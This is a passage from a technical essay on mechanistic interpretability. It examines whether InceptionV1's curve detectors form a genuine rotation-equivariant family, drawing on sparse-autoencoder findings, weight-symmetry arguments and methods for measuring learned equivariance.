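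In the two earlier layers, many units also respond, more weakly, to their preferred curve turned upside down. The researchers call these weaker responses echoes. They plausibly occur because the early units detect small curves, and a short arc is nearly straight. The echoes are gone by mixed3b. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* reaches a similar conclusion about this layer by a different method. The curve features it extracts match themselves only after a full turn, whereas a line feature also matches itself after half a turn.

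Curve detectors are harder to identify in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. When tested with drawings, unit 406 (4a:406) looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, apart from some confusing responses at two other angles. In photographs, however, it fires for the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They believe several other apparent curve detectors in this layer also correspond to particular objects, but acknowledge that where to draw the line is a judgement call.

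For 4a:406, the drawings were misleading and photographs corrected the error, the reverse of what happened with 3b:379 and tick marks. Testing with a plain arc can rule out explanations that require more than an arc, but it cannot distinguish a curve detector from a detector of an object whose outline contains that arc.

Looking for rotated copies of 4a:406 might have helped here. Cups and pans, like numerals, usually stand upright in photographs, so finding no rotated copies would be a reason to doubt that 4a:406 detects curves in general.

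### The gaps in the family

The circular plot for mixed3b has two large gaps between the petals at the top and some smaller ones at the bottom, which means that no unit in the family prefers curves at those angles. This seems to conflict with the researchers' claim that the ten units collectively span all orientations, and with the statement by Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In* that they cover the full 360 degrees.

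A gap matters more when the bumps are narrow. In the invented example above, with neighbours 36 degrees apart, a curve halfway between them excited both to 67% of their maximum. If one unit were missing, its neighbours would be 72 degrees apart, and a curve halfway between them would excite each to only 20%. The family would still respond, which is perhaps enough to say that it spans the circle, but its largest activation would no longer stay the same as the curve turned. A faint curve at a well-covered angle could then produce the same peak activation as a clear curve in the gap.

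Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that some families are missing members. The researchers in the 2020 study thought that "double curve" detectors, also found in mixed3b, helped fill the gaps in the curve family. Each of these detectors responds to curves at two very different orientations, and the researchers had not counted them among the ten.

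A double curve unit cannot fill a gap on its own, because its activation is not enough to tell which of the two curves is present, but it could fill one in combination with other units. If one curve excites the double unit together with unit A, and the other excites it together with unit B, then each curve has its own direction in activation space even though neither has its own unit. This would be superposition. In 2020 the researchers had no good tool for finding such directions.

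### Gorton's missing detectors

Sparse autoencoders made the search possible. InceptionV1 splits each stage into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the curve detectors of mixed3b are mostly in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. Gorton trained an autoencoder on that branch alone. The branch has 96 channels, and the autoencoder had eight directions per channel, for a total of 768. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce little activity. The autoencoder processed about five billion activations during training.

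Gorton also checked that the network was the one the Circuits researchers had studied. The version for newer software differed slightly in one layer, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected it. Without that correction, a new curve detector might have belonged to a different network.

The test used the same kind of drawn curves and the same two types of plot as the 2020 study. Some of the autoencoder's directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles where no unit did, and their petals filled several of the gaps on the circular plot. Fel and colleagues re-examined the same layer in 2026 and also found that autoencoder directions fill most of the gaps left by the units.

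Gorton then looked at a double curve detector, unit 359 of mixed3b. Of the three autoencoder directions that relied on it most heavily, one responded to curves on the left, one responded to curves on the right, and the third was still a double curve detector. The first two are what one would expect if two separate features share the unit. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and tested this by training two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve direction fell, while the maximum activations of the left and right directions grew.

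To see why the penalty has this effect, suppose a left curve raises unit 359 by 3 and another unit by 4 (the numbers are invented). The autoencoder could represent this with a single left-curve direction that points at that combination, at a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. It could also use a double curve direction along unit 359 at a strength of 3 and another direction for the rest at a strength of 4, for a total of 7. Both options reproduce the activations perfectly, but the penalty is proportional to total strength, so a stronger penalty gives the left-curve direction a larger advantage.

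This reasoning assumes that left and right curves usually appear separately. If they nearly always appeared together, a single direction for the pair would incur a smaller penalty than two, and a stronger penalty should have favoured the double curve direction. The result therefore shows that two separate curve features describe the activations more compactly than one double feature does. It doesn't show whether later layers treat the two curves differently. Finding out would require following the two directions forward through the weights, or suppressing one of them and seeing what changes.

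The same autoencoder found two features in a unit that seemed to represent only one. Unit 376 responds to the boundaries of objects, with a preference for fur on one side. Gorton found one direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. Two features can therefore share a unit without producing an obvious second petal in a plot of orientation, so the plot would not have revealed them.

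### Was this a successful prediction?

There is a good case that finding the missing curve detectors is evidence for genuine features, since a real curve family should have members at the missing angles. The angles of the gaps and the method of measuring them had been public since 2020, which left little room to adjust the test to suit the answer. The test could also have failed, because the autoencoder might have found directions only at the familiar angles, or directions that still mixed curves at the missing angles with unrelated patterns.

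But nobody had registered the prediction. The 2020 researchers noticed the gaps and suggested that double curve units helped to fill them, but they did not say how many hidden detectors to expect or what would count as not finding one. Gorton describes the paper as "a very early report" and presents its findings as examples, without systematically showing how typical they are. The plots show only a subset of the new curve detectors, and Gorton claims that these detectors fill several of the gaps, not all of them.

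The number of directions matters too, as the number of channels did for the original family. If one in 50 of the 768 directions responded to arcs by accident (an invented rate) and the gaps made up a fifth of the circle, about three would land in a gap. At a rate of one in 1,000, the expected number would be about 0.15. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, because the new detectors respond to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations much as the original units do. But a count of how many of the 768 directions pass the test, and at which angles, would be more convincing than a selection of good examples.

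It is also unclear how surprising success would be. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so the autoencoder had plenty of examples from inside the gaps. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also found in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) that autoencoders can divide a continuous range into many small pieces. If mixed3b represents the angle of a curve smoothly, new directions in the gaps are more or less to be expected. In that case, they would be good evidence that the network represents curves at those angles, but much weaker evidence that it has a separate detector for each.

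The experiment on unit 359 comes closer to a proper prediction, though a smaller one. Gorton suspected that the leftover double curve direction was an error of the autoencoder, and trained new autoencoders that could have shown otherwise. The gap-filling result is better described as an expectation that was met. It followed from treating the family as real, but people recognised it as a test only afterwards.

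Both findings also come from a single trained network, the one in which the Circuits researchers found the family of curve detectors. Their comparison with a network forced to have 16 rotated copies of its units was a riskier test, because it concerned features in a network they had yet to train. A stronger version of Gorton's test would start with a different network, measure the gaps between its curve units, and publish the missing angles before anyone trained an autoencoder on that network.

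## Do the weights show the same symmetry as the responses?

Rotating a photograph and recording which units fire tests only the units' responses. Researchers can also examine the weights leading into those units. If the ten curve detectors are rotated copies of one detector, their incoming weights should also be copies, each rotated by the same angle as its detector.

### The rule for symmetric weights

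Write W(a → b) for the weight from unit a in one layer to unit b in the next. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues give the condition for symmetric weights as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T is a transformation such as a rotation, and T(a) is the unit that takes over from a once someone has transformed the image. Two pairs of units that are related in the same way therefore have the same connecting weight.

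Ordinary convolution is the case in which T is a shift. If we count each position of a channel as a separate unit, the rule becomes

W((x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)) = W((x₁+Δx, y₁+Δy, a) → (x₂+Δx, y₂+Δy, b))

A detector at column 10 gives the input at column 8 the same weight that a detector at column 20 gives the input at column 18. A shift changes the positions but not the channels a and b. A rotation turns the positions about a point and also replaces each channel with the next member of its family.

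A short calculation shows that the rule produces equivariance. Unit b's total is the weighted sum of its inputs, z_b = Σ W(a → b) xₐ, taken over all units a. Suppose that rotating the image moves each activation xₐ to the unit T(a). Unit T(b) then has the total Σ W(T(a) → T(b)) xₐ, which by the rule equals z_b. The total has moved from b to T(b), as equivariance requires. Replacing negative totals with zero preserves this, because the network does it to every unit in the same way. Each unit also adds a constant to its total, and *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) includes the condition that these constants match across a family.

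InceptionV1's architecture enforces equivariance only for shifts, but Olah and colleagues also found circuits that are roughly equivariant to rotation. They sort these circuits into three kinds by whether the inputs, the outputs or both change when the image rotates.

### From invariant inputs to a rotated family

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, could get their orientation in at least two ways. They could combine unoriented texture detectors, placing one kind on each side, or inherit an orientation from earlier units. The detectors might respond identically either way, so the researchers looked at the weights.

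*High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with a single detector and its inputs from conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a. Most of these inputs fall into two groups. One group excites the detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors in the family have different spatial patterns, but their inputs divide into the same two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

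To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights as a sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern paired a mix of input channels with a map of where that mix excites or inhibits the detector. One of the two strongest patterns had a high-frequency mix, and the other had a low-frequency mix. When the researchers showed the network artificial textures, both mixes responded to how fine the texture was, and their responses depended little on its angle. The maps were nearly opposite, with the low-frequency mix exciting a detector where the high-frequency mix inhibited it. The mixes stay the same from one detector to the next, while the maps rotate. This is the simplest form of the weight rule, since T leaves the input channels alone and changes only their positions.

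The result may be this clean partly because of the architecture. InceptionV1 reduces the output of conv2d2 to a small number of channels before applying the 3 × 3 filters, which closely resembles the factorization. However, the researchers recovered similar pairs of patterns from other networks, including some without this bottleneck.

One exception is unit 181 of conv2d2, which detects contrasts between textures and seems to have an orientation of its own. If unit 70 of mixed3a used that orientation, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe. Instead, unit 181 contributes as if it were another detector of fine texture. The researchers suggest that it may just respond more strongly to fine patterns, so the mismatch may come from their description of unit 181 and not from the circuit.

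### From a rotated family to invariant outputs

Olah and colleagues show several colour contrast detectors, which detect green on one side and purple on the other, feeding into two centre-surround units, one for green surrounded by purple and one for purple surrounded by green. A centre-surround unit responds to the same pattern at every angle, so T(b) = b and the rule reduces to W(a → b) = W(T(a) → b). Each contrast detector's weights into the unit are the same as its neighbour's, turned by one step.

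A green spot on a purple background has purple to the left of green at its left edge, green to the left of purple at its right edge, and purple above green at its top edge. A unit for green spots should therefore give each contrast detector a positive weight on the side of the spot where the detector's green half faces inwards and a negative weight on the opposite side, and a unit for purple spots should have these signs reversed.

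The colour circuit has the high-low frequency pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. The high-low circuit has two inputs (the fine and coarse mixes) and one output for each orientation, while the colour circuit has one input for each orientation and two outputs.

The rule also covers units that look the same after only some rotations. A 180° rotation leaves a detector for vertical boundaries between objects unchanged but turns a high-low frequency detector into its opposite. The boundary detector should therefore give equivalent weights to the high-low frequency detector and its opposite. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found roughly this in unit 345 of mixed3b, which responds to vertical boundaries. A change of texture across a vertical line excites the unit strongly whichever side has the finer texture.

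### From one rotated family to another

When the inputs and outputs both have an orientation, the weights depend on the angle between them. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with the connections from the simpler curve detectors in mixed3a to the curve detectors in mixed3b, at four orientations a quarter-turn apart. In the table, each row is a mixed3a detector, each column is a mixed3b detector, and the directions show which way the preferred curve opens.

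| Early detector | Late: up | Late: right | Late: down | Late: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | + | p | − | q |
| Right | q | + | p | − |
| Down | − | q | + | p |
| Left | p | − | q | + |

Early detectors excite late ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The letters p and q are the weights between detectors a quarter-turn apart. The rule doesn't fix the values of p and q, but all the p entries must be equal, as must all the q entries. Moving one row down and one column to the right turns both detectors by the same angle, so the entry stays the same.

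Each entry is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the grid has to rotate with the detectors. With this rule, four grids (100 weights) are enough to specify all 16 (400 weights).

In the grids that Olah and colleagues describe in *Zoom In*, the positive weights between detectors of the same orientation form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late detector in effect detects a shorter, matching curve at each point along its own curve. If the early detector is tilted slightly relative to the late one, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that the early detector lines up with. One would expect this of a unit that pieces together a long arc from short ones, though the symmetry rule doesn't require it.

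A small example shows what the inhibition might be for. We ignore position and set the + connections to 1, the − connections to −1, and p and q to 0. Suppose an upward-opening curve produces early activations of 8 (up), 1 (right), 3 (down) and 1 (left), where the 3 is the echo from the earlier layers. The late up detector gets 8 − 3 = 5. The late down detector gets 3 − 8 = −5, which becomes 0, and the other two also get 0. The inhibition has removed the echo, which is probably part of why the curve detectors in mixed3b have none. If the curve turns to open to the right, the early activations become 1, 8, 1 and 3, and the late ones become 0, 5, 0 and 0.

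Now suppose the late right detector's connection from its opposite has a weight of −0.5 instead of −1. The same curve then produces 5 in the up detector and 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 in the right detector. Both are still good curve detectors, and a graph of their responses would show two similar bumps, but the symmetry is no longer exact. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that treating the family as equivariant could hide such exceptions.

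They also say they chose the displayed curve detectors to make the circuit as simple as possible, with clean weights and even spacing. They did the same for a circuit that links detectors of different hues, and note that units responding to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, have more complex weights. Their examples therefore show that symmetric circuits exist in InceptionV1, but give little evidence of how closely a typical unit follows the rule. The real curve family has uneven spacing and gaps, so it can't follow the rule exactly.

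### A curve circuit written by hand

If the researchers understood the curve circuit, they should have been able to build one. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, ending with curve detectors. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, says that this network has around 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network.

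The recipe begins with Gabor filters, which are small striped edge detectors. These combine into rudimentary line detectors, then into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and finally into full curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of the shape it detects. Because each stage repeats roughly the same unit at several angles, Shah estimates that there is about 50 times less to understand, or the equivalent of 1,000 parameters.

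*Curve Circuits* reports that the handmade detectors approximate the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the recipe is sufficient for detecting drawn curves. *Zoom In* had described many smaller weights whose role the researchers didn't understand. If those weights had been essential for detecting a plain arc, a version built only from the understood parts should have performed badly.

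The match doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same recipe, because different weights can produce similar responses to a limited set of drawings. The evidence that it does comes from reading the original weights. The handmade detectors are also not robust to colour and texture, according to Shah, whereas the originals respond to curves largely regardless of either. The recipe must leave out the original wiring that provides this robustness. Replacing the originals in InceptionV1 with the handmade detectors and measuring the network's accuracy would show how much the missing wiring matters.

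### A network with the symmetry built in

Olah and colleagues took the reverse approach with a network they trained on ImageNet. They forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation. The weights obeyed the rule by design, so the question was which features the network would learn.

In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary and divot detectors as well as its curve and oriented fur detectors. Boundary detectors use several cues to detect the edge of an object, and divot detectors respond to sharp curves that stick out.

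They call the prediction "pretty non-trivial", with some justification, because a network that gets 15 extra orientations without having to learn them might have used its remaining capacity for quite different patterns.

However, the network's accuracy was very low because the researchers put no effort into tuning it, so the result is poor evidence that these patterns are useful for classifying photographs. It may instead suggest that the patterns are easy to learn from photographs, whether or not they help much with the task. This would fit the hypothesis that rotated families are a by-product of the images.

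The researchers matched the units by eye and didn't report how many families had no match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that InceptionV1 had 12 families in this layer and that an unrelated network had a 30% chance of containing a convincing lookalike for each one. We would then expect three or four matches by chance. The true rate is probably lower for something as specific as parting fur, but nobody measured it. A useful control would have been to ask people to match units without telling them which network was trained on real labels and which on scrambled ones.

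Theodosis and Ba (2022) made a similar comparison in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An ordinary network and two networks with built-in rotations learned similar-looking first-layer filters. This agrees with Olah and colleagues' result, but it is a much easier test because first-layer filters mostly resemble edge detectors, which image networks commonly learn. The comparison was again by eye.

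### How far are the weights independent evidence?

Symmetric weights produce equivariant responses, and the argument also works in reverse. Suppose that T(b)'s total for the transformed input always equals b's total for the original input. Subtracting one from the other gives

Σ [W(T(a) → T(b)) − W(a → b)] xₐ = 0

for every possible set of activations xₐ. This can only be true if every difference in the brackets is zero. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, proved a general version of this for layers whose activation function is strictly increasing. Such a layer is equivariant to a group of permutations exactly when those permutations preserve the pattern of its weights.

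InceptionV1's activation function, ReLU, isn't strictly increasing because it is flat below zero, but one can apply the argument to the totals before ReLU. *Curve Detectors* treats these totals in mixed3b as a linear function of the activations in mixed3a. This is a slight simplification because, as *Zoom In* points out, the bottleneck between the two layers contains another ReLU.

If the curve families in both layers respond equivariantly, the weights between them are almost certain to be symmetric too, so treating the weights as separate evidence that a family is real would mostly count the same evidence twice. Like the symmetry of the responses, the symmetry of the weights doesn't help determine what the family detects.

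But the reverse argument needs the equation to hold for a wide variety of activations, and the rotation test used only photographs that already excited one of the units. Weights that those photographs barely engage could differ between family members, and the test would not detect it. Examining the weights covers every possible input, so it adds evidence here, although less than it could, because the published examples concentrate on hand-picked units and large weights.

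The link to the weights is much weaker if we know only that the whole network's output has a symmetry. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) describes images in which every important pattern always appears in several orientations. A network could detect each pattern in just one orientation and still give the right answer when the image is rotated. Its output would be invariant on those images even though its layers were not equivariant.

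*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proved that if an identifiable network is exactly equivariant from input to output, every layer must also be equivariant, apart from inactive units. Roughly, a network is identifiable if any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by harmless changes, such as reordering the units. Many kinds of network are identifiable, but it is still not known whether deep ReLU networks are. One difficulty is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of opposite filters can pass a signal through unchanged. A network that uses such pairs could be equivariant without having a transformed copy of each filter.

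The theorem also gives little reason to expect rotated curve detectors. Turning a photograph upside down changes an ImageNet classifier's output, so the network as a whole isn't equivariant to rotation. But early layers may become equivariant even when the task isn't symmetric. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained small networks on handwritten digits that were upright, randomly rotated, or rotated with the angle included in the label. The early and middle layers were about equally equivariant to rotation in all three cases. This equivariance came more from rotated copies of filters in separate channels than from individually symmetric filters.

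Mirror images are a better test of the link between output and weights, because flipping a photograph horizontally rarely changes its class. Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter in a trained network, reordered the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the original weights are symmetric, the averaged network should work about as well as the original. The test uses all the convolutional filters, so it doesn't depend on picking out clean examples.

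Averaging the weights of one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with those of its mirror image lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 75.9%. Averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the network was much closer to its own mirror image than to another network. When Bökman and Kahl trained a ResNet-50 with an explicit penalty for changing its output under mirroring, averaging it with its mirror image lowered accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%.

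However, networks with more invariant outputs didn't always have more symmetric weights. A ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO changed its output less under mirroring than the 80.3% network did (relative error 0.17 versus 0.28). Yet it lost about 17% of its accuracy when averaged with its mirror image, while the other network lost about 5%. Some of this difference could come from the matching method, which Bökman and Kahl acknowledge is imperfect. If the difference is real, the weights contain information about symmetry that isn't visible in the outputs.

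For the curve detectors, the weights are probably most informative about what the units detect. In the recipe behind the handmade circuit, the line detectors that excite a curve detector lie along the arc. If the units were tick-mark detectors, we would expect those line detectors to lie across it. The tick-mark hypothesis is still partly right. *Curve Detectors* describes units in conv2d2, two layers before the main family, that respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles. Later curve detectors use input from these units, and the researchers think this contributes to the later detectors' sensitivity to perpendicular lines.

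## How can a family be found and measured without choosing it by eye?

People found the first rotated families by looking through the units of InceptionV1 and grouping those that looked alike. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, count this manual inspection as a limitation of Olah and colleagues' work. The problem for the argument from symmetry is selection. Someone who has found nine curve detectors and wants a tenth can choose from about 470 other channels in mixed3b, and one of them may look good enough at the missing angle. A fixed procedure that returns the same ten units would be better evidence, but an automatic procedure can have a selection problem too.

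### Sorted noise looks like a family

The obvious procedure is to show every unit the same curves at many angles and sort the units by the angle at which each responds most. In a plot with one row per unit and one column per angle, both a real family and noise then appear as a bright diagonal band.

If a unit's average response at each of ten angles is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest of the ten will average about 1.5 and the other nine about −0.17. Every unit will therefore seem to have a preferred angle. With 100 such units, about ten will peak at each angle, so a plot of the units sorted by peak angle will show an unbroken diagonal, and the units will seem to cover the whole circle.

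Neuroscientists often sort cells by the time or place at which they fire, but sorting may produce a sequence even in random data. Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex*, recorded from mice running along virtual tracks and found cells that fired near landmarks, each at its own distance. Sorted by distance, the cells formed a sequence that repeated at every landmark. The researchers expected sorting alone to produce a diagonal ridge, so they shuffled the places where each cell fired and sorted the shuffled cells in the same way. Activity on the ridge was 1.8 times the background in the real data and 1.2 times in the shuffled data. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* notes the same risk and includes a similar check.

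A more direct fix is to sort the cells using half of the data and plot the other half. In the example above, a unit's response to new stimuli at its supposed favourite angle would average 0 instead of 1.5, and the diagonal would disappear. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* describes three such splits: the first half of the session against the second, alternating quarters, and odd trials against even ones. The researchers could still decode time from the cells' activity better than chance, but the results were noisier. For the full sequence of five events, only two of the five subjects had p-values below 0.05. All five did when the researchers left out the last event, for which they had less data. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, researchers ordered one mouse's cells using 500 seconds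 of a recording, and the sequences also appeared outside that stretch.

The two halves have to contain different images, because a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. The noise is the accidental content of the photographs, such as a bright window that happens to be in the pictures with upward-facing curves.

The curve detectors have passed an informal version of this test. Researchers could read each unit's preferred angle from photographs, and the units responded to drawn curves near the same angle. The bumps in their responses are also smooth and strong, so sorting noise does not plausibly explain these ten. That risk would be greater in a search through hundreds of units or thousands of sparse autoencoder directions, where nobody examines each one for months.

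Such a search also needs a rule for which units to count. Kinkhabwala and colleagues scored each cell on how well its firing matched the landmarks, and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of shuffled scores. About 13% of their 789 recorded cells passed. The same cutoff would be far too lenient for mixed3b, because about 24 of its 480 channels would pass by chance, more than twice the number in the curve family.

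One could also score the whole plot. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a sequentiality index for artificial networks that adds two quantities: how evenly the units' peaks are spread out, and how much each unit's activity near its peak exceeds its activity elsewhere. The index was higher for a trained network than for an untrained one. For a rotated family, it would be worth reporting the two quantities separately, because the curve detectors have strong peaks but gaps in their coverage, while noise units can have excellent coverage but weak peaks.

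### Measuring a whole layer

Another approach is to avoid choosing units at all and ask whether a whole layer's activations change predictably when the image rotates. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a map M that satisfies

φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of activations for image x and g is the transformation. They required the same M to work for every image. If φ is invertible, some such map always exists, because one can reconstruct the image from the activations, rotate it, and run the network again. What matters is therefore whether M is simple. They took M to be a matrix A plus a constant b, and fitted both by minimising

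λ R(A) + average of ℓ(φ(gx), Aφ(x) + b)

where ℓ measures the prediction error and R penalises complicated matrices.

The choice of penalty mattered. Lenc and Vedaldi began with HOG, an older, hand-designed description of an image that counts edges at several orientations in each small cell. Turning an image upside down permutes these counts exactly, so an exact solution exists. Fitting the matrix without a penalty failed to find it, because even a small patch required about a million coefficients. Allowing only five non-zero coefficients per output worked perfectly. A permutation matrix has just one non-zero coefficient in each row, so this limit favours maps that are close to permutations.

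They then tested AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They gave the network a transformed photograph, applied a fitted correction to the activations of one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. On untransformed photographs, the network's top guess was wrong 43% of the time.

| Layer corrected | Error after 90° rotation | Error after vertical flip |
|---|---|---|
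| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 44% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 47% | 46% |
| 4 | 49% | 48% |
| 5 | 53% | 51% |

A linear correction undoes nearly all of the damage from rotation in the first layer, but less of it in deeper layers. This is good evidence that early layers are approximately equivariant to rotation, but not that they consist of families of rotated features. When Lenc and Vedaldi limited the number of coefficients per output, the best setting was 25 for AlexNet and five for HOG, so AlexNet's maps were further from permutations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises the method because it covers only affine maps, needs an optimisation step and is hard to interpret.

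Gruver and colleagues' measure needs no fitting. One rotates the image by a tiny angle t, runs the network, rotates the output back by the same angle, and measures how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x)] at t = 0

Here ρ₁(t) is the rotation of the input, ρ₂(t) is the rotation of the output, and Lf is the Lie derivative, which is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. The chain rule splits this error into a contribution from each layer, which the layers after it magnify or reduce.

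Across 410 image classifiers, the more accurate networks had lower equivariance error. Transformers, which don't have convolution's built-in translation symmetry, had about as little error as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. Much of the error came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid reappears as a false coarse pattern. Downsampling can cause aliasing, and so can replacing negative values with zero, because it creates sharp corners in a smooth map.

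Equivariance is difficult to measure in rotated families because one has to specify ρ₂, the effect of the rotation on the activations. For a layer of feature maps, Gruver and colleagues' example code rotates each map in space and compares each channel with itself. When an arc turns away from the third curve detector's preferred angle and towards the fourth's, the third detector's activation falls, which counts as an error. The shift in activation from one detector to the next, which defines a rotated family, therefore raises the score for non-equivariance.

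Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, made the same assumption in their main experiments on ordinary convolutional networks. They trained these networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and the networks classified more than 98% of test digits correctly. But apart from a small early jump, no layer became more equivariant during training. They limited this conclusion to the "naive" case in which every channel rotates in place, so the result doesn't rule out channels that exchange roles.

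Bruintjes and colleagues allow for this exchange. For channel c, they search the layer for the channel c′ whose rotated map best matches:

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ )

They average this over the channels to get a score for the layer. They use correlation because cosine similarity, the more common choice, rises when a layer's activations have a larger mean. In one network, equivariance scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on correlation.

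In six large networks trained on ImageNet, the early layers were more equivariant than invariant to rotation, as expected if they contained rotated copies of features. Convolutional networks were more rotation-equivariant in their intermediate layers than two networks without ordinary convolutional layers. But rotation equivariance in intermediate layers had little relation to accuracy, although translation equivariance had some. With only six networks, this is weak evidence either way, and it doesn't support the idea that rotated families exist because they help with classification.

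This measure is the closest of the group to a search for families, but it works only for quarter turns. Ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart have no exact match after a quarter turn, because 90 degrees is two and a half steps, so even an ideal curve family would get less than a perfect score. The measure is also subject to a version of the sorting artefact, because the best of many matches can look good by luck. If correlations between unrelated maps were spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the best match among 20 channels would average about 0.37, and the best among 480 about 0.6. Bruintjes and colleagues confirmed that their measure gives perfect scores to small handmade networks that should get them, but they reported no baseline for unrelated channels. Choosing each channel's partner on one half of the images and computing the correlation on the other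 half would remove most of the bias.

The newest of these measures, introduced in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026), needs neither the fitting nor the search. It relies on the fact that in an equivariant layer, the activations for an image determine those for the rotated image, and vice versa. The paper's example is a Sobel filter, which measures how brightness changes from left to right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filter's outputs before and after a quarter turn share only 0.195 of their information. After a half turn they share all of it, because the output only changes sign, and nobody has to specify that change in advance. A quarter turn moves the information to the filter that measures change from top to bottom, so the two filters together are equivariant although neither is on its own.

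Shared information is hard to measure in a real layer. Nearly every list of activations is unique, so even randomly paired lists seem to determine each other. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Take a set of images and compute how similar each pair's activations are, which gives a table K. Rotate all the images and compute a second table K′. After centring both tables,

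CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

If rotation acts on the activations as an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, the two tables are identical and CKA is exactly 1. Permutations are orthogonal, so an ideal rotated family has a CKA of 1. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a value of 1 doesn't prove it. The researchers also compute CKA with the images and their rotated versions randomly mismatched, to estimate the value expected by chance.

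Their comparison with the Lie derivative shows how much the assumed output action can matter. They tested four networks, one of them equivariant by construction, on sets of points in the plane. On a normalised version of the local equivariance error, that network came last, at 0.9999, and an untrained network came first, at 0.25. With 1 − CKA, the equivariant network scored 0 and the untrained one 0.46. The untrained network did well on the first measure because its outputs hardly changed whatever the input was. In further tests, adding rotated examples to the training data raised the CKA of the final layer on most tasks, but recolouring photographs was an exception.

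A good score can also be misleading when researchers fit or propose a specific map. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, studied how activations change when an object's hue changes. A random orthogonal matrix, not fitted to any data, could match the true change better than a correctly fitted matrix on one geometric score, even though it completely disrupted the later layers. Lenc and Vedaldi's method guards against this kind of error by passing the corrected activations through the rest of the network.

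### Why a layer's score can't pick out its features

Even a perfect measure of a layer's equivariance would not identify any features. Suppose that rotating the image by one step multiplies the layer's activations a by a matrix R:

a(gx) = R a(x)

Now describe the same activations in different coordinates, b = Qa, where Q is any invertible matrix. Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old units. Then

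b(gx) = Q a(gx) = Q R a(x) = (Q R Q⁻¹) b(x)

The new coordinates also change in a fixed way, with Q R Q⁻¹ in place of R. So if one set of coordinates is equivariant, every set is, including those in which no individual coordinate is meaningful. CKA doesn't change if Q is orthogonal, because similarities between images stay the same.

Ten ideal curve detectors make a good example. Number their activations a₀ to a₉, and let a rotation by 36 degrees move each activation one place along. The discrete Fourier transform describes the same ten numbers as a sum of waves around the circle:

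cₖ = Σ aⱼ e^(−2πijk/10)

Here i is the square root of −1, and k is the number of times the wave repeats around the circle. Rotating the image replaces aⱼ with aⱼ₋₁, so

cₖ → e^(−2πik/10) cₖ

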